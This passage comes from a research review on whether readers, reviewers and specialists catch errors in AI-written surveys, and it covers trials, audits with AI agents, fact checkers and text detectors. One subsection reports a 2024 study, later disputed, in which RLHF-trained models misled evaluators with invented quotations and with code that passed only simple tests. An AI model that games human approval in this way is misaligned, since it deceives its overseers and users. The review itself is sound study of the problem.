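These readers were less qualified than journal reviewers. Half were medical students, and those who reported their time spent a median of 20 minutes. Many did not fully do the task. Only 30 per cent said they had searched both main tables for discrepancies, and others had read for the paper's conclusions. But those who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5 per cent of the errors. It is therefore hard to blame the low recall on the request for a verdict, though a longer and better-paid search might have found more.

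The results also show that some errors are much harder to spot than others. One figure in the paper implied that a patient had a negative score on a heart-failure scale that has no negative values, and none of the 260 readers noticed. If each reader had had the average 4.7 per cent chance of spotting it, the chance of everyone missing it would have been about four in a million. The estimates of undetected errors described earlier assume that all errors are equally easy to find, which was far from true in this paper.

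### What training adds

Training helped the BMJ's reviewers only slightly. The table shows how many of the nine major errors each group found afterwards.

| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-study package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, the self-study group found an average of one more error than the untrained group, and the workshop group found 0.83 more. By the third paper, the gaps had shrunk to 0.66 and 0.47 and were no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for baseline scores and multiple comparisons. The trained reviewers had not got worse, but the untrained reviewers had caught up somewhat, perhaps because they had practised on two papers, because the third paper was easier or because weaker reviewers had dropped out.

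Editors also scored the quality of each report from 1 to 5. On the second paper, the self-study group averaged 2.85 and the untrained group 2.56. The difference of 0.29 points was smaller than the 0.4 the team had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

Training had its clearest effect on reviewers' recommendations. For the second paper, 92 per cent of the self-study group and 84 per cent of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76 per cent of the untrained group. Rejection was the right answer for these papers, but the trial included no sound paper for comparison, so it cannot show whether training made reviewers better at telling good work from bad or only made them harsher. The team also did not measure false alarms, which would have helped to settle this.

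Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten randomised trials in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) and concluded that training may have little or no effect on the quality of peer review. Its evidence on error detection, which it rates as low-certainty, comes from a single trial with 418 reviewers, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7. These figures match those for the third paper in the BMJ trial, so they almost certainly come from the same data.

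Longer courses might improve reviews more. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reports, but people who choose such training may already differ from those who don't. The journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* ran a four-hour workshop in 1995, and *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* (1998) compares reviewers who chose to attend with others who had similar ratings beforehand. Attendance had no effect on the quality of their reviews.

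People are poor judges of whether training has helped them. About four in five of the BMJ's trainees expected their reviews to improve. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (Wong, Strowd and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in which 78 neurology residents reviewed manuscripts with planted errors over about a year. Half had a mentor to discuss each review with. The mentored residents were more likely to feel they understood research methods better, but their knowledge test scores and the quality of their reviews did not differ significantly from those of the others. Average test scores fell in both groups.

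Giving reviewers a narrower task looks more promising. Chauvin and colleagues (2019) trained early-career researchers to use an online tool for detecting inadequate reporting (missing information that readers need) in clinical trial papers. The trained researchers detected it more often than the journals' usual reviewers did. The people, the training and the task all differed, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which ordinary reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials.

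### From clinical trials to surveys

A reviewer who knew how a trial should work could find the methodological errors planted in the BMJ trial by reading the manuscript. But most reviewers would have to open the cited source to find many of a survey's errors, such as the missing "convex" in the gradient descent example. The BMJ trial did not test whether reviewers do that.

For this reason, reviewers who read only the survey will probably catch fewer than about 30 per cent of source errors. They could catch more with the source open at the right page, because comparing two sentences can take less expertise than judging a trial's design. Field errors look harder to catch than source errors in either case, since the BMJ's reviewers often missed errors of context.

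Other conditions of the trial made the task easier than checking a survey would be. The reviewers were experienced, the topics required no specialist knowledge, and each paper had 14 errors. Some reviewers discovered that the papers were altered versions of published articles and so searched harder, although others assumed that a published article must be sound. Readers of a survey with one error every few pages have much less reason to be suspicious.

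A journal also has more than one reviewer, whereas someone who asks an AI system for a survey is usually the only person who reads it. If each reviewer finds 30 per cent of the errors and they work independently, two will together find at most 51 per cent and three at most 66 per cent. They will find fewer if some errors are much easier to find than others, as biased randomisation was.

Omissions are another difficulty. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. Seven of the errors escaped every system, and all seven were omissions. The BMJ figures don't show how human reviewers would do on a survey that leaves out an important study.

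The trial with neurology residents came close to testing people on a survey, because one of its five manuscripts was a systematic review with ten planted errors, which 49 residents reviewed. But Wong and colleagues scored only the reviews of the first and last manuscripts, both clinical trials, and they scored quality, not the number of errors found. They also created the errors by breaking reporting guidelines, which for a systematic review cover things like how the authors searched for studies, so even counting every error the residents caught would have shown little about whether readers notice when a survey misstates its sources.

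## Experts checking machine-written research reports

Huang and colleagues tested whether specialists notice when a machine-written survey misstates the literature, which the peer-review trials did not test. They asked doctoral students to check claims in deep research reports on the students' own topics, first alone and then with an AI agent that challenged their verdicts.

### Choosing the specialists and the claims

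The students worked in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they would be checking. The team preferred students to professors because the senior researchers in its pilot audits had broad knowledge but were often less attentive to fine detail.

Each student wrote six questions on narrow topics they knew well. Three AI systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, then wrote two reports each. The student picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each system. The students' test set contains 15 reports, so there were probably only five students.

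The team selected about 40 claims from each report, favouring those that the report's argument depends on and those that an automated checker had marked as doubtful.

For each claim, the students chose one of three verdicts. "Supported" means that sources back every part of the sentence and no equally credible source contradicts it. "Contradictory" means that a reliable source refutes at least one part, and "inconclusive" means that the evidence is missing or conflicting. The students judged each claim against the whole literature, not just the cited source, so the task covers field errors as well as source errors.

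Among the 621 claims, the team hid 143 that it already knew to be true or false. It had made 120 of these false by altering sentences from the reports, guided by its classification of errors by stage of work. In one report, the figure for antibiotic resistance genes in typical farmed or polluted soils was about one per 1,000 bacterial cells, and the team changed it to one per 300. In another sentence, it swapped the names of two cited papers. A third sentence described a study of people learning a language with an app, in which perseverance was one of several factors associated with better listening scores. The team changed the sentence to make perseverance the primary factor.

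The other 23 hidden claims were true. Each was a narrow statement with a citation, and a language model and then a person had checked it against the cited source. The students knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay, which averaged about $30 an hour, so they had good reason to be careful.

### Interpreting the 60.8 per cent

Working alone, the students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8 per cent), although they reported high confidence in their verdicts. Because 84 per cent of the hidden claims were false, this score mainly reflects how well the students recognised false claims. Rejecting every hidden claim would have scored 84 per cent, but the students could not have known this, and most of the other claims they were checking were true.

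The published totals imply that the students caught between 53 and 73 per cent of the 120 planted errors. They made 56 mistakes, either accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. If they rejected no true claims, they missed 56 errors and caught 64. If they rejected all 23 of the true hidden claims, they missed 33 errors and caught 87. The real figure is probably near the lower end, because the true claims had citations that directly confirmed them.

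This estimate assumes that an "inconclusive" verdict on a false claim counted as correct. Huang and colleagues merged "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported" when they scored automated checkers, but they do not state whether they did the same for the students. They sort the hidden claims only into supported and unsupported, which suggests they did. If they did not, some of the 56 mistakes may be false claims that a student doubted but put in the wrong category. They also do not break down the students' mistakes by the type of error in the claim, so we cannot tell from the study whether a distorted number is easier to catch than a lost qualifier.

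A faulty answer key probably does not explain the low score. About a month after the last round, the team showed the students the hidden claims and explained how it had made them. The students agreed with the key in all but one case (99.3 per cent). People who have just learned how someone altered a sentence tend to agree that it is wrong, but agreement this high suggests that the students could recognise the errors once someone pointed them out.

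Even a recall of 53 per cent is well above the roughly 30 per cent achieved by the BMJ's reviewers. But the students had an easier task, because they were given one sentence at a time and asked whether it was true, whereas a reviewer or ordinary reader must first notice which sentences to doubt. Someone reading a whole report would probably catch fewer errors than the students.

The sample is also small. If the 143 verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, but they came from a handful of people and 15 reports, so the real uncertainty is larger. The study is good evidence that capable, motivated specialists accept many false claims in their own field, but it cannot give a reliable rate for specialists in general or show whether some fields are harder to check than others.

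### Auditing an agent's objections

The team then had the students reconsider their verdicts in a procedure it calls Audit-then-Score. An AI agent reads a claim in the context of its report, searches the literature, and gives a verdict with reasons. If its verdict differs from the recorded one, the student compares the agent's reasons with those on record and adopts the agent's verdict only if its evidence is stronger. The revised verdicts become the record for the next round, and the team scores the agent against them.

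The students did three rounds of this, each with a stronger agent. The first round used SmolAgents, a general-purpose open-source agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The second used DeepFact-Eval, a checker the team had built, on the same model, and the third used DeepFact-Eval on the newer GPT-5. The students did not know how good the agents were, and the team warned them that both the agents' verdicts and their own contained mistakes.

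Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8 per cent to 80.4, 85.3 and finally 90.9 per cent. Huang and colleagues also show how verdicts changed when students met an agent. Their percentages add up to the accuracy after the first audit round, and they convert exactly into numbers of claims:

| Student alone | Agent | Student after the audit | Claims | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4 |
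| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2 |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8 |

The agent misled students on only 2.8 per cent of all claims, but it had few chances to do so. In the 23 cases where the student was right and the agent wrong, the student gave in 4 times (17 per cent). When the agent was right and the student wrong, the student accepted the correction in 32 of 40 cases.

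The students did not simply defer to the agent. It was right on 104 claims, so students who always adopted its verdict would have scored 73 per cent. By choosing between its reasons and their own, they scored 80 per cent, higher than either the agent or the students had scored alone.

When the student and the agent were both wrong, no student corrected the mistake at that stage. This is largely a result of the procedure, since a shared mistake gives the student no dispute to settle. A different agent can reopen the question later. Only 13 hidden claims still had a wrong verdict after the third round, so students must have corrected at least 3 of these 16 by then. But if a student and every available agent misread the literature in the same way, the audit will not correct the error.

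The rise to 90.9 per cent may not mean that the students got better at telling true claims from false ones. Because 84 per cent of the hidden claims were false, anything that made the students more sceptical would have raised their score. After the third round they had caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors, or 89 per cent. But all 13 of their mistakes could have been false alarms, so the published totals allow a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0 to 57 per cent on the true claims. A set with equal numbers of true and false claims would have settled whether the students had improved.

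The study also had no control group of students who reconsidered their verdicts without an agent, so some of the improvement may come from looking at the same claims again. However, the 32 corrections in the first round were all on claims where the agent was right, which suggests that its evidence mattered.

### What the checking cost

The whole collection contains 944 claims from 20 reports, including 323 claims from five computer-science reports that the team's own annotators checked. Building it took more than 400 hours of expert work, or at least 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking a report with 300 claims would take about 127 hours, or more than three working weeks, while an AI system can write such a report in minutes.

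The first, unaided round took 65.5 per cent of the experts' time on the students' test set. The audits took less time because fewer claims needed attention in each one: 361, then 247, then 182. Huang and colleagues replayed the recorded decisions to estimate the final accuracy if students had settled only some of the disputes. It would have been 89.5 per cent if they had settled a random three quarters in each round, and 76.2 per cent if they had settled a quarter. A user with limited time could therefore skip some disputes, but not most of them, with little loss of accuracy.

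### Automated checkers on the same claims

The team also ran automated checkers on the 621 claims, using the students' final verdicts as the answer key. Four of them, FactCheck-GPT, SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE, search the web for evidence on small factual statements and base their verdicts mainly on the short extracts the search returns. Another, GPT-Researcher, is a deep research tool that the team repurposed for checking.

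DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to work out what a claim means, then searches for relevant documents and summarises them. Because a summary can omit the detail needed to judge the claim, it then checks each document for answers to specific questions. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more before giving a verdict.

| Checker | Accuracy (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Cost per claim |
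|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5 | 63.0 | negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0 | 48.8 | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9 | 59.4 | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5 | 41.7 | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1 | 1.1 | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3 | 11.0 | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4 | 11.8 | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 | 87.2 | 8.1 | not given |

About 60 per cent of these claims were true, so a program that accepted everything would have scored about 60 per cent. All four extract-based checkers did worse. They tended to reject a claim whenever the search found no matching passage, which happens often when the evidence is spread across a long paper. By contrast, GPT-Researcher rejected almost no true claims, but its published scores imply that it accepted about three quarters of the false ones, apparently because it treated a source on the same topic as support.

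DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1, accepted just over a fifth of the false claims. One was the field error described earlier, about training dedicated models to score long texts. The checker found the sentence in the cited paper and looked no further. It also accepted a sentence that described several sets of test questions as requiring multi-step reasoning, although one of those sets is generally considered single-step.

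These scores probably overstate how well DeepFact-Eval performs, because two versions of it had proposed changes to the answer key and students had accepted many of them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated audits can make a key fit an agent's habits, and they plan to have experts recheck it periodically.

Older collections are a useful check on DeepFact-Eval because it was not used to label them. Its verdicts matched the existing labels on 85 per cent of 188 scientific claims from SciFact and 82 per cent of 200 general claims from Factcheck-Bench, but on only 55 per cent of 200 expert-labelled sentences from ExpertQA.

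The team had experts judge 30 of the disputed ExpertQA sentences again, without seeing either verdict, and the experts agreed with the checker on 28. This suggests that experts' first labels are often wrong, though the experts could use language-model tools this time, which may have pulled them towards an AI system's view. In the re-examination of SciFact, experts could settle ten of the disputes they compared, and they preferred the checker's reading in only four.

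### Narrow expertise and agreement

The students checked reports on questions they had written themselves, and they had picked the reports they felt surest about. In the pilot with language-model researchers, a specialist in one area was slower and less accurate on another. This suggests that checkers would score lower on reports further from their specialty, although the pilot cannot show by how much. If so, a scientist from a nearby field would probably score below 60.8 per cent, and a lay reader lower still.

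Annotators in the pilot also lost concentration after the first few claims and did worse as a session went on. A full report can require hundreds of decisions. For the main study, the team built an interface that let students save their work, take breaks and jump from a claim to its place in the report, features that most people who check a survey don't have.

Narrow expertise makes it hard to find a second qualified judge, and agreement between two judges is only weak evidence that they are right. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a related task in which scientists judged individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Two scientists independently assessed 908 of these criticisms and agreed on whether they were correct 85.8 per cent of the time. However, Cohen's kappa was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the agreement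 expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Kappa is calculated from the observed agreement pₒ and the agreement expected by chance pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ, the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.80, because two judges who each independently call about 89 per cent of the criticisms correct will agree on most of them whatever they know. If both judges accepted criticisms at that rate, they both rejected about 36, and only one of them rejected another 129. They therefore agreed on most acceptances but on few of the much rarer rejections.

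Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to such lopsided data, was 0.82, which is almost perfect agreement on the usual scale. Neither number measures how often the judges were right. Two experts checking a survey in which most claims are true could likewise agree on nearly all of them and still identify different errors, or miss the same ones.

### Smaller studies of expert judgement

Most other studies in which experts judge AI-written research have no hidden claims, so they measure how many errors the experts reported, not how many there were. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that analyses data, searches the literature and writes reports. Scientists judged 102 statements from three of its reports and found 79.4 per cent accurate. They could not see the code or papers the system had cited, so they had to repeat the analysis or search for evidence themselves.

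Accuracy varied with the type of statement. The scientists confirmed 47 of 55 statements based on data analysis (85.5 per cent), 23 of 28 based on the literature (82.1 per cent) and 11 of 19 that combined or interpreted findings (57.9 per cent). With only 19 statements, the last figure has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and the gap between it and the literature figure could be due to chance. Edison Scientific, which develops the system, also ran the evaluation.

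The overall figure depends on how accurately the scientists judged the statements. If they caught 60 per cent of the false statements and never rejected a true one, the 20.6 per cent they rejected would imply that about 34 per cent were false. If they also wrongly rejected a tenth of the true statements, the two kinds of mistake would nearly cancel out, and about 21 per cent would be false. Mixing in a few claims already known to be true or false, without telling the scientists which they were, would have shown which estimate is closer.

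*Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) assessed surveys of language-processing research written by Google's and OpenAI's deep research tools. The evaluators judged that the rate of misinformation was not particularly high. They noticed other faults more readily. The tools were below average at finding the more valuable papers, cited social media, and often relied on existing surveys instead of the original work. The evaluation was small, and the evaluators recommend repeating it with more reports and more people. Their verdict on misinformation is also hard to interpret, because specialists in the hidden-claim test accepted many false statements and these evaluators may have missed some too.

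For *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), two people audited five AI-written research papers by hand without knowing which AI system had written each one. The numbers were almost always right. The remaining errors were mostly conclusions broader than the evidence, such as a claim about "linear classifiers" when the experiment had tested only logistic regression. An automated auditor had passed some of these sentences because a narrower version of each claim was true. Five papers are too few to estimate an error rate, but the pattern fits the weaker results for interpretive statements in the *Kosmos* evaluation. Surveys are full of such statements, and checking figures against a table will not reveal the errors in them.

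Planted errors give a more direct measure, and *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) used them in a small experiment. An AI system wrote a paper about its own work on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and the team inserted claims that misrepresented the code or the research records. Four reviewers had an hour with the paper and the code. They raised 21 objections, only one of which matched an inserted error. Some of the other 20 may have been valid criticisms of existing faults, so the result is weak evidence about precision. Recall was very low, even though the reviewers had the code, which could have exposed many of the errors.

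Another four reviewers, who also had an AI assistant and the full research records, found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the first group. With only four people in each group, one unusually careful reviewer could change the averages a lot, and access to the records may explain part of the difference. The difference is large enough to justify a bigger trial, but it isn't enough to predict how much such an assistant would help readers of surveys.

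None of these experiments tests whether experts notice omissions. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. For each of eight research projects, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic listed up to 50 important papers, and three AI tools from mid-2025 did the same. The experts then marked which of the AI tools' suggestions were relevant. Fewer than 6 per cent of the references appeared on both the human and the AI lists.

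The experts said that about half of the references they had left out but Gemini had included were relevant, as were about 86 per cent of those from ChatGPT's deep research mode. They probably knew some of these papers but had not ranked them among the most important. The overlap between the experts' and the tools' references is also understated, because the team counted a paper as two different references if the expert and the AI tool had put it in different categories, such as "recent" and "highly cited".

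Checking the references' accuracy took much less expertise. The team compared them with a bibliographic database and searched for the titles. They found that 3 per cent of the AI tools' references did not exist and 64 per cent were real papers with at least one wrong detail, such as the year or link. A 2026 model made neither kind of mistake when the team repeated the search for one project.

Relevance is a matter of opinion, as Hell and colleagues note, and only one expert judged each project. But if a specialist's list leaves out many papers that the same specialist considers relevant, it is a poor standard for identifying omissions.

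## How readers judge fluent text and guess who wrote it

The doctoral students who checked hidden claims had instructions to judge each sentence. Most people who read a survey instead form a general impression of how reliable it is and check only what seems doubtful, if they check anything. How easy the prose is to read affects that impression, and the reader's belief about who wrote the survey can too.

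### Why ease of reading raises belief

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for the ease with which a person takes in information. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on older experiments in which people were more inclined to believe a statement if they had seen it before or if the print was easy to read. One explanation is that familiar information is easy to take in and is also usually true, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth.

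Judging scientific writing by its fluency used to make some sense. Clear, well-organised prose took education and many hours of work, so it was some evidence that the author was competent. Economists call this a costly signal, which is informative only while it is hard to fake.

Suppose that half of all surveys on a topic are reliable, and that 80 per cent of the reliable ones and 40 per cent of the unreliable ones are well written. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a well-written survey is reliable are the original odds multiplied by how much more common good writing is among reliable surveys:

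1 × 80/40 = 2

Odds of two to one mean a 67 per cent chance that the survey is reliable. Suppose instead that AI systems write most surveys, and that 95 per cent of reliable and unreliable surveys alike read well. The ratio is then 95/95, so the odds stay at one to one and good writing is no evidence of reliability. A reader who still treats it as evidence will put the chance at 67 per cent when it is 50.

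### Rating true and false texts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people can tell accurate text from fabricated text when both are well written. They recruited 81 people online and excluded anyone who claimed expertise in the topics. Each participant read three short academic summaries, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were accurate, while others matched them in length and scholarly tone but contained inventions, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China.

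One of the three summaries had no label, one had a "Made with AI" notice, and one had a sidebar listing its sources and how many of its claims had passed a check.

| Shown with the summary | False summaries | True summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" notice | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Sidebar of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without a label, readers rated the false summaries slightly higher than the true one. One participant explained that the texts "sound believable and well written".

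The difference was not statistically significant (p = .43). If readers on average rated true and false texts the same, a gap at least this large would still appear in 43 per cent of such experiments. The p-value implies that the data are compatible with anything from a preference of about 1.7 points for the false summaries to one of about 0.7 points for the true one, so the result doesn't show that readers are unable to tell true texts from false ones.

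The topics also differed between the true and false summaries. Without a label, the only true summary was about quantum computing, while the false ones were about silk and matcha. The topics were reversed for summaries with the "Made with AI" notice, where the false one was about quantum computing and the true ones were about silk and matcha. If readers rated any text on quantum computing 1.08 points lower, perhaps because the topic sounds stranger, and any true text 0.58 points higher, the gaps would be −0.50 and +1.66, exactly as in the table, even if the notice did nothing to help readers tell true from false. The experiment therefore shows that laypeople can find invented scholarship quite believable, but it is weak evidence that they cannot distinguish it from the truth at all.

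The sidebar's effect is much too large for the topics to explain. But the team had set the sidebar by hand so that it was always right, and participants only had to believe it. When the team tested a working version of the score on 200 AI answers, it was barely better than chance. Given one false answer and one correct one, it would rate the false one as less reliable 53.5 per cent of the time. Nobody tested how readers respond to a sidebar that rates a false text as reliable, but they might believe that sidebar too.

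In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) studied trust among people with more relevant knowledge. Their 69 participants had studied computer science or statistics, and most had written or reviewed machine-learning papers. They rated abstracts of published papers in three versions: the original, one edited by the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, and one the same model wrote from the full paper. About half the participants knew which version they were reading.

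Akpinar and colleagues conclude that telling readers the source of an abstract itself raises trust, even when AI wrote the whole abstract. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust in the fully AI-written abstracts was significantly above neutral among readers who knew the source, but not among those who didn't. However, the estimates were 0.54 with disclosure and 0.51 without, so disclosure made almost no difference for these abstracts. The gap was larger for the original abstracts (0.78 with disclosure and 0.38 without) and the edited ones (0.83 and 0.28). Nobody checked the abstracts for errors, so the study cannot show whether the readers' trust was justified.

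### Readability, confidence and unchecked output

People who find a text easy to read tend to change less of it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 297 people with a background in computer science edited abstracts of published papers and could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Some received the original abstract and others a version by GPT-4o. Among those who did not know the source, people given the AI version changed about 63 fewer characters on average, rated the text more readable (73 out of 100, compared with 68 for the originals), and were more confident in their edited abstracts.

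Readability seems to explain part of that confidence. People given an AI-written abstract were 2.34 points more confident on the study's slider. When Hazra and colleagues accounted for readability ratings, the difference fell to 1.25 points and was no longer statistically significant. But when they also included gender and education, it was 2.24 points and significant, so it is unclear how much of the difference readability explains. Each person also rated both confidence and readability, and someone who likes an abstract may score it highly on everything.

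This confidence was not clearly misplaced. Reviewers accepted 71 per cent of the edited AI abstracts and 73 per cent of the edited originals, a difference that could easily be chance. The study shows that people edit a text less when it reads well, though people with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the originals. Someone who checks a survey may also change less when the text reads well. The study doesn't show that readable prose hides mistakes, because it measured editing and had no planted errors.

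Some people report high trust in AI output that nobody has checked. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people try a tool that helps write systematic reviews. Most were students and researchers in software engineering. The tool drafts research questions, search terms and a report, and the user must approve its work at several points before it continues. After about 15 minutes, participants rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two of them (35 per cent) chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, another 22 were neutral and 19 expressed low trust.

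Participants who expected the tool to save them more time also trusted it more, although the correlation was modest (0.30), but about 70 per cent wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand. Someone who reports high trust in an interview or questionnaire would not necessarily skip the checks, and some participants may have thought the question referred to checks beyond the required approvals. Islam and colleagues did not measure the reports' quality, so some of the trust may have been deserved. However, a user can meet each approval requirement with a single confirmation, and someone who already trusts the output has little reason to read it first.

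### Training models on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If people approve of wrong answers that look right, this training could teach the model to produce them.

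*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this idea. The team trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, which evaluators had ten minutes to test. The evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in reading tasks and 10 students who knew the programming language.

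The team used two kinds of reward for the reading task. One imitated human judgements of answers to the task's questions, and the other imitated the general preferences of users who compare chatbots online. For the programming task, the team rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that evaluators mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before and after (%) | Wrong answers accepted before and after (%) |
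|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59 to 35 per cent. They spent no less time checking, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

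Ease of reading is only one way for a wrong answer to win approval. On the reading task, the models became more convincing by arguing more consistently for wrong answers and supporting them with invented quotations and statistics. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs passed.

Later work has cast serious doubt on the cause of these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

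The study still shows that people under time pressure accept many well-argued wrong answers, whatever made the models misleading. It is no longer good evidence that ordinary training on approval makes this worse. Its models were also tiny by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the systems that write surveys now.

### Can people recognise machine-written text?

Participants in the study by Akpinar and colleagues were bad at telling whether a machine had written a text. Those who didn't know the source classified texts as human, AI-edited or AI-written, and were right in 35 of 98 cases, or 36 per cent. Random guessing would have given about 33 per cent. This suggests that if fluency and approval are poor guides to accuracy, readers may also struggle to protect themselves by distrusting machine-written text.

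Participants recognised only 3 of the 33 abstracts that the model had written by itself. They attributed 20 of the 33 (61 per cent) to a human, a higher share than for the abstracts that humans had written (14 of 32, or 44 per cent). One reader praised an AI-written abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher", while another blamed a human author's complicated phrases on a language model. All the participants had used language models, so some familiarity is evidently not enough. People who work with AI prose every day might do better, and a long survey gives them more evidence than one abstract.

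Specialists did better on an easier version of the task. For *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced headache doctors each wrote a summary of 200 to 300 words on one clinical question. Three AI models answered the same ten questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each doctor then judged the four summaries for each of five questions they had not written about, and picked the one they thought a person had written.

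The doctors were right in 32 of 50 cases (64 per cent), against 25 per cent expected from guessing. If the 50 choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, but only ten people made them. The doctors also knew that exactly one of the four summaries was by a human and could compare them side by side, whereas a reader usually has a single text and doesn't know how many people or machines worked on it.

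The doctors started from 10 and took off a point for each flaw they noticed. The table compares the resulting correctness scores with how often the doctors mistook each model's summary for the human one.

| Author | Average correctness | Times chosen as human |
|---|---|---|
| Headache specialists | 9.14 | 32 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 9.12 | 9 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 8.16 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8.56 | 2 |

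The human summaries and Sonnet's were almost equally correct, so knowing who wrote each one would not have helped a reader find the more accurate one. It would have helped more with GPT-4o, whose summaries lost about a point more than the specialists'. But readers mistook GPT-4o's summaries for human writing more often than Llama's, even though GPT-4o's scored lower for correctness, so sounding human was not a reliable sign of accuracy even among the models. These summaries date from early 2025, and newer models may score differently.

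The doctors rarely used errors to identify the author. They more often mentioned focus, completeness, the choice of references and signs of clinical judgement. Some took typing and grammar mistakes as a sign of a human author, and one summary recommended "inhalation of 100%" without naming the substance. Others noticed that the text of an AI summary wrongly described it as a systematic review. The correctness scores count only the flaws the doctors noticed, and the test with hidden claims showed that specialists can accept many false claims in their own field.

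### What software can detect

Programs that try to detect machine-written text do well only under some conditions. *PeerPrism*, by Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues, tested seven of them on peer reviews of machine-learning papers. The collection contains 674 human reviews, 3,840 that six models from 2025 wrote on their own, and thousands of human reviews that a model had reworked. In one group of reworked reviews, the model had expanded the reviewer's criticisms with details and arguments from the paper.

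| Detector | Human reviews flagged as AI (%) | AI reviews flagged (%) | Human reviews expanded by AI, flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.9 | 88.9 | 18.1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 9.5 | 89.3 | 74.0 |
| Lastde++ | 9.8 | 45.6 | 62.5 |
| DetectGPT | 36.9 | 51.5 | 15.3 |
| GLTR | 66.2 | 30.0 | 28.4 |
| RADAR | 24.9 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Binoculars | 2.9 | 19.6 | 13.4 |

Anchor and Fast-DetectGPT classified about 90 per cent of the purely human and purely AI reviews correctly. This figure slightly overstates how well they work, because most of the reviews were AI-written and a program that flagged every one would have scored 85 per cent. Their low false-alarm rates are better evidence that they work. GLTR and RADAR flagged human reviews more often than AI ones, so a flag from either was evidence that a person had written the review.

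The two best detectors mostly disagreed on the expanded reviews, which have a machine's wording but mostly a person's criticisms. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 74 per cent of them and Anchor only 18 per cent. Both results are reasonable because the detectors measure different things. Fast-DetectGPT measures how closely the wording matches what a language model would probably produce. Anchor has a model write its own reviews of the same paper, then measures how similar they are in meaning to the review being tested.

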